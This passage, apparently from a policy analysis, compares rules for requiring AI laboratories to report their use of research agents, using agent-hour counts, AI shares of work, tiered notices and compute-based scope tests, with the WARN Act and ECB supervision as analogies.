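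If that laboratory counts only the agents on its own systems, it avoids all four rules, so combined thresholds still need a good attribution rule. But combining thresholds does make avoidance harder, since the laboratory has to outsource more than 60% of its agent-hours to avoid the combined rule, compared with 22% for the count alone.

With the combined rule, it also matters less whether the diversified company's total covers all technical staff or only AI researchers. Across all its technical staff, the company exceeds the count threshold. Its AI researchers alone run only 864,000 agent-hours, but their AI share is 90%, so the company still has to report. A law could therefore limit both figures to AI research, which would exempt a bank with 20,000 programmers but still require the diversified company to report.

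The perfect score depends heavily on the inputs. The thresholds and all the staff numbers and ratios in the table are invented, except the frontier laboratory's ratio. The start-up uses 16,000 agent-hours and the smallest laboratory 288,000, so any minimum between the two would separate them. Real laboratories may fall between them. At OpenAI's ratio, a laboratory with SSI's 50 staff would use 45,600 agent-hours and would not have to report unless its ratio rose to 12.5. One with Thinking Machines' 120 staff would use 109,000, just above the minimum. Lowering the minimum to 40,000 would include the laboratory of SSI's size, but also a 13-person software firm with the start-up's ratio.

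A company with fewer than about 156 research staff reaches an 80% share before it reaches the minimum of 100,000 agent-hours, so the minimum determines when it reports. The share determines this for companies with between 156 and 1,560 staff, and the count determines it for larger ones. These staff cutoffs depend only on the thresholds and on q being 1, not on the invented companies.

### A law with the same structure

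The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act of 1988, a US law usually called the WARN Act, works in almost the same way. It requires employers to give notice of a mass layoff that affects at least 50 people who make up at least 33% of the employees at a site, or at least 500 people whatever the percentage. A layoff of 60 people at a site of 150 requires notice, while a layoff of 400 at a site of 2,000 does not. The Act generally covers only employers with 100 or more workers.

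The percentage exempts many layoffs. *The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act* (2003), a study by the US government's audit office (GAO), found that 45% of the 7,097 mass layoffs in 2001 fell outside the Act because they affected less than a third of the workforce. About 415,000 people lost their jobs in those layoffs. GAO's earlier *Dislocated Workers* (1993) found that about a quarter of 115 layoffs affecting 250 or more people were exempt for the same reason.

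The combined rule would leave a similar gap. A company with 1,875 researchers and 900,000 agent-hours has a share of 75%, so it would not have to report, even though it runs three times as many agents as the near-frontier laboratory. A government worried about thin oversight may accept that, but one worried about the size of the AI workforce may not.

The Act also offers some evidence on how complex thresholds affect compliance. The threshold for plant closures is simply 50 people affected, with no percentage to calculate. GAO estimates that in 2001 employers gave notice of 46% of the closures that required it, but only 26% of the layoffs that did. Employers told GAO that they found it hard to work out whether a layoff met the thresholds, and those thresholds were the most common subject of the 68 court decisions that GAO reviewed. Lawyers said that some employers manipulated the numbers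 or spread layoffs over time to stay below the thresholds. GAO suggested that Congress consider simplifying the calculation. Complexity may not explain the whole gap in notice rates, because employers could also pay workers instead of giving notice or ask them to waive their rights, and they may have done so more often in layoffs.

The combined rule would cause disputes about laboratories that pass the two levels in different months. Suppose a laboratory has a share of 85% and 90,000 agent-hours in March, then hires 100 people and has a share of 79% and 120,000 agent-hours in April. It passed the level for share only in March and the level for agent-hours only in April. The law would have to specify whether this meets the combined threshold.

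Other regulators also combine absolute and proportional thresholds. The European Central Bank directly supervises banks with more than €30 billion of assets, according to Banco de España's *The banks supervised by the ECB under the SSM*. It also supervises banks whose assets exceed 20% of their home country's GDP, unless those assets are below €5 billion. Unlike a bank, which cannot inflate its country's GDP, an AI company can inflate its own human hours by reclassifying staff.

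### When an agent-hour replaces less human work

All the shares in the table assume a q of 1. If q is 0.25, meaning four agent-hours replace one human hour, the results change a lot.

| Company | Agent-hours per human hour | AI share if q = 1 | AI share if q = 0.25 | Lowest q that gives an 80% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier laboratory | 5.7 | 85% | 59% | 0.70 |
| Near-frontier laboratory | 30 | 97% | 88% | 0.13 |
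| Software start-up | 20 | 95% | 83% | 0.20 |
| Diversified company | 1 | 50% | 20% | 4.00 |
| Fast-growing laboratory | 6 | 86% | 60% | 0.67 |
| Outsourcing laboratory, all agents | 10 | 91% | 71% | 0.40 |

With q at 0.25, a share threshold alone requires the start-up to report but not the frontier laboratory. Of the five companies that a government would want to hear from, only the near-frontier laboratory still has to report. The result changed only because the estimate of what an agent-hour is worth changed.

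This is because an 80% share is the same as a ratio of 4/q. That ratio is 4 when q is 1 and 16 when q is 0.25, and only the two smallest companies are above 16. The 0.25 is invented but not extreme, since one of OpenAI's staff polls implies a q of about 0.07. With that q, none of the model companies would reach 80%.

Any share that adds human time to agent time requires an exchange rate between the two, and nobody has measured one well. If companies estimated q themselves, the frontier laboratory would have to report with an estimate of 0.71 but not with 0.69, and no auditor could tell which was right. The exchange rate may also differ between companies. If an hour of the start-up's agents replaced less than about two sevenths as much human work as an hour of the frontier laboratory's, the frontier laboratory would have the higher share despite its lower ratio.

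Lawmakers could avoid estimating q by fixing it at 1, but a threshold of 80% of the work would then just be a minimum ratio of 4. It would be more honest to write that ratio into the law. The law would still have to define who counts as a researcher, but a company could calculate the ratio from its records. Shares that use one unit throughout, such as the portion of research chips that run agents, don't need q either, though a company can still inflate the total.

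The combined rule is less sensitive to q because the count does not use it. When q is 0.25, the frontier, diversified and outsourcing laboratories still have to report because of their agent-hours. Of the six laboratories, only the fast-growing one has a different result, reporting in month 11 instead of month 3. But if the law measured only the diversified company's AI research, that company would not have to report, because its share there would fall from 90% to 69%.

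### A light notice and a full report

A law could also attach different duties to different levels of use. For example, a company might have to send a short notice each month once its agents ran for 100,000 hours, and a full report once they ran for 1,000,000. The notice might give agent-hours, human research hours, and the agent-hours run through suppliers. The full report could also cover what the agents are allowed to access and how people check the agents' work.

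The next table compares the notice threshold with the other rules by how many of the six model companies each one misclassifies, assuming that the government wants to hear from all of them except the start-up.

| Rule | Mistakes if q = 1 | Mistakes if q = 0.25 | Mistakes if q = 1 and the outsourcing laboratory counts only its own systems | What an auditor has to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share only | 2 | 5 | 3 | Agent-hours, human hours and q |
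| Count of 1,000,000 only | 2 | 2 | 3 | Agent-hours |
| Either | 1 | 2 | 2 | Agent-hours, human hours and q |
| Combined rule | 0 | 1 | 1 | Agent-hours, human hours and q |
| Count of 100,000 only | 0 | 0 | 0 | Agent-hours |

The low count does best, although it and the high count are the simplest rules. It catches the outsourcing laboratory even when only the laboratory's own systems are counted, because their 384,000 agent-hours are still well above the threshold. The fast-growing laboratory would send its first notice in month 1, ten months before its first full report.

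These tallies depend entirely on the invented companies, and the selection makes the low count look better than it should. A business software company with 1,000 programmers and a ratio of 1 would use 160,000 agent-hours. If the law counted agents outside AI research, a count of 100,000 alone would require the company to send the notice, but the combined rule would exempt it because its share is only 50%. Adding the share to that count only exempts companies like this, with moderate counts and low shares. If the notice takes an hour to prepare, the exemption is hardly worth the extra definitions and audits, but it might be if every notice led to an inspection.

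Tiers would also save officials' time. Suppose 40 companies pass the low threshold and eight of them also pass the high one, and that officials need 15 minutes to read a notice and 20 hours to read a full report. Reading 40 notices and eight full reports would take 170 hours a month, about one full-time job. Requiring full reports from all 40 companies would take 800 hours, or about five jobs. The number of companies above 100,000 agent-hours is unknown, so a government could start with notices alone and set the higher threshold after a few months.

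Under tiers based only on counts, the near-frontier laboratory would never have to file more than a notice, even though each of its researchers has 30 agent-hours to supervise for every hour they work. The government could calculate that ratio from the notice and ask for a full report. A ratio works better for choosing which companies to ask than as a legal threshold, because choosing the wrong company only results in an unnecessary request.

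### A scope test before the threshold

Software companies and banks would matter less if the law applied only to companies that develop advanced AI. The most detailed recent proposal of this kind is *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for federal law by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). It would cover a developer that has trained or begun to train a model with at least 10^26 operations and has also spent at least $100 million on training models in the past year. It would not cover the start-up, whatever its AI share.

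The spending test would add little at first, because 10^26 operations cost about $210 million at $3 an hour for a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second. The test would start to matter once that cost had fallen by half. Critics of California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, had warned that cheaper compute would bring ever more ordinary models over the compute threshold. The bill gained a similar $100 million test for this reason, according to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025).

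Training compute is convenient for a scope test because officials can check it easily. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* concludes that it may work best as an initial filter for finding companies to examine more closely. Ansari (2026) takes a similar view in *Beyond Training* but points out that the EU, UK and former US thresholds do not cover inference, the computing that agents use when they work. Ansari suggests that a capability that would otherwise take 10^26 operations of training might need only 10^24 if the model did more computing during inference.

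Research automation could make the filter less effective. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a developer whose covered model discovers a more efficient design, which the developer then uses to train a model below the threshold. They ask whether the new model should count, and how to divide the credit between the AI and the people involved. A laboratory whose agents reduced the compute needed for a frontier model could fall outside the law. ARI proposes that the regulator review the compute threshold on a fixed cycle, which would help only if the reviews kept pace with efficiency gains.

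Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to regulate the company instead of the model, with a trigger such as its yearly spending on AI research or compute. Chan and colleagues note that standard tax definitions of research could make spending figures easier to compare. Judging by the model companies, a spending test could work with a fairly low threshold. At $22 per agent-hour, the near-frontier laboratory spends about $76 million a year on agents. If its 60 staff cost $1 million each, its total is about $136 million, excluding training costs. The start-up's agents would cost about $4 million a year at the same hourly rate.

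ARI covers a developer only if it meets both tests, so the near-frontier laboratory would be exempt until it trained a very large model, however much it spent on smaller ones. A law could instead cover developers that meet either test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) raises the idea of using several thresholds, each sufficient by itself, to bring more kinds of AI system under audit. If the alternative test were $100 million in research spending, the law would cover the near-frontier laboratory and still exempt the start-up. This approach would require defining and auditing a second figure, though accountants already check companies' spending.

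### Reporting both numbers with no threshold

A law may not need a usage threshold if a scope test already limits it to a few developers. Under ARI's blueprint, every covered developer would file confidential disclosures on research automation each quarter, whatever its level of use, and report material changes within four business days. The government would publish an annual report with aggregate figures.

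If those disclosures included agent-hours and human research hours, officials would notice growth that leaves the share unchanged, such as a laboratory doubling both its staff and its agents. Such growth could be common. Chan and colleagues expect AI to make human labour more valuable before full automation, because it makes each person more productive, so laboratories might keep hiring while they automate.

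Companies would also have no usage threshold to stay just below. They might still dispute what a "material change" is, but the law could define it in numbers, such as a doubling of agent-hours since the last filing. An auditor could check that against the logs without knowing q.

The two totals would not show how independently the agents work. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers disclose whether their models typically run for seconds, minutes, hours or days without a person steering them. An agent-hour of 60 one-minute tasks, each with a person waiting for the answer, needs different oversight from an hour in the middle of a three-day run. Developers could distinguish the two by adding one line to the report.

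Without a threshold, however, the scope test alone determines which companies report. If the near-frontier laboratory falls outside that test, the government receives nothing from a company whose agents do 97% of the work. The light notice could fill this gap if it applied to any company with 100,000 agent-hours of AI research, whether or not the company was large enough for the main law. The government would then need an auditable definition of AI research for companies it does not otherwise regulate. Chan and colleagues suggest that software could classify the jobs a company submits to its computing cluster, and an auditor could check the classifications by sampling.

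Officials would also have to decide for themselves when the figures warranted action. They could keep internal levels and revise them as they learned more, which is easier than amending a statute, but companies would be less certain what to expect. Timing would remain a problem either way. Chan and colleagues warn that many such metrics measure automation that has already happened, so by the time they look alarming there may be much less time to intervene. Quarterly filing would add up to three months to that delay.
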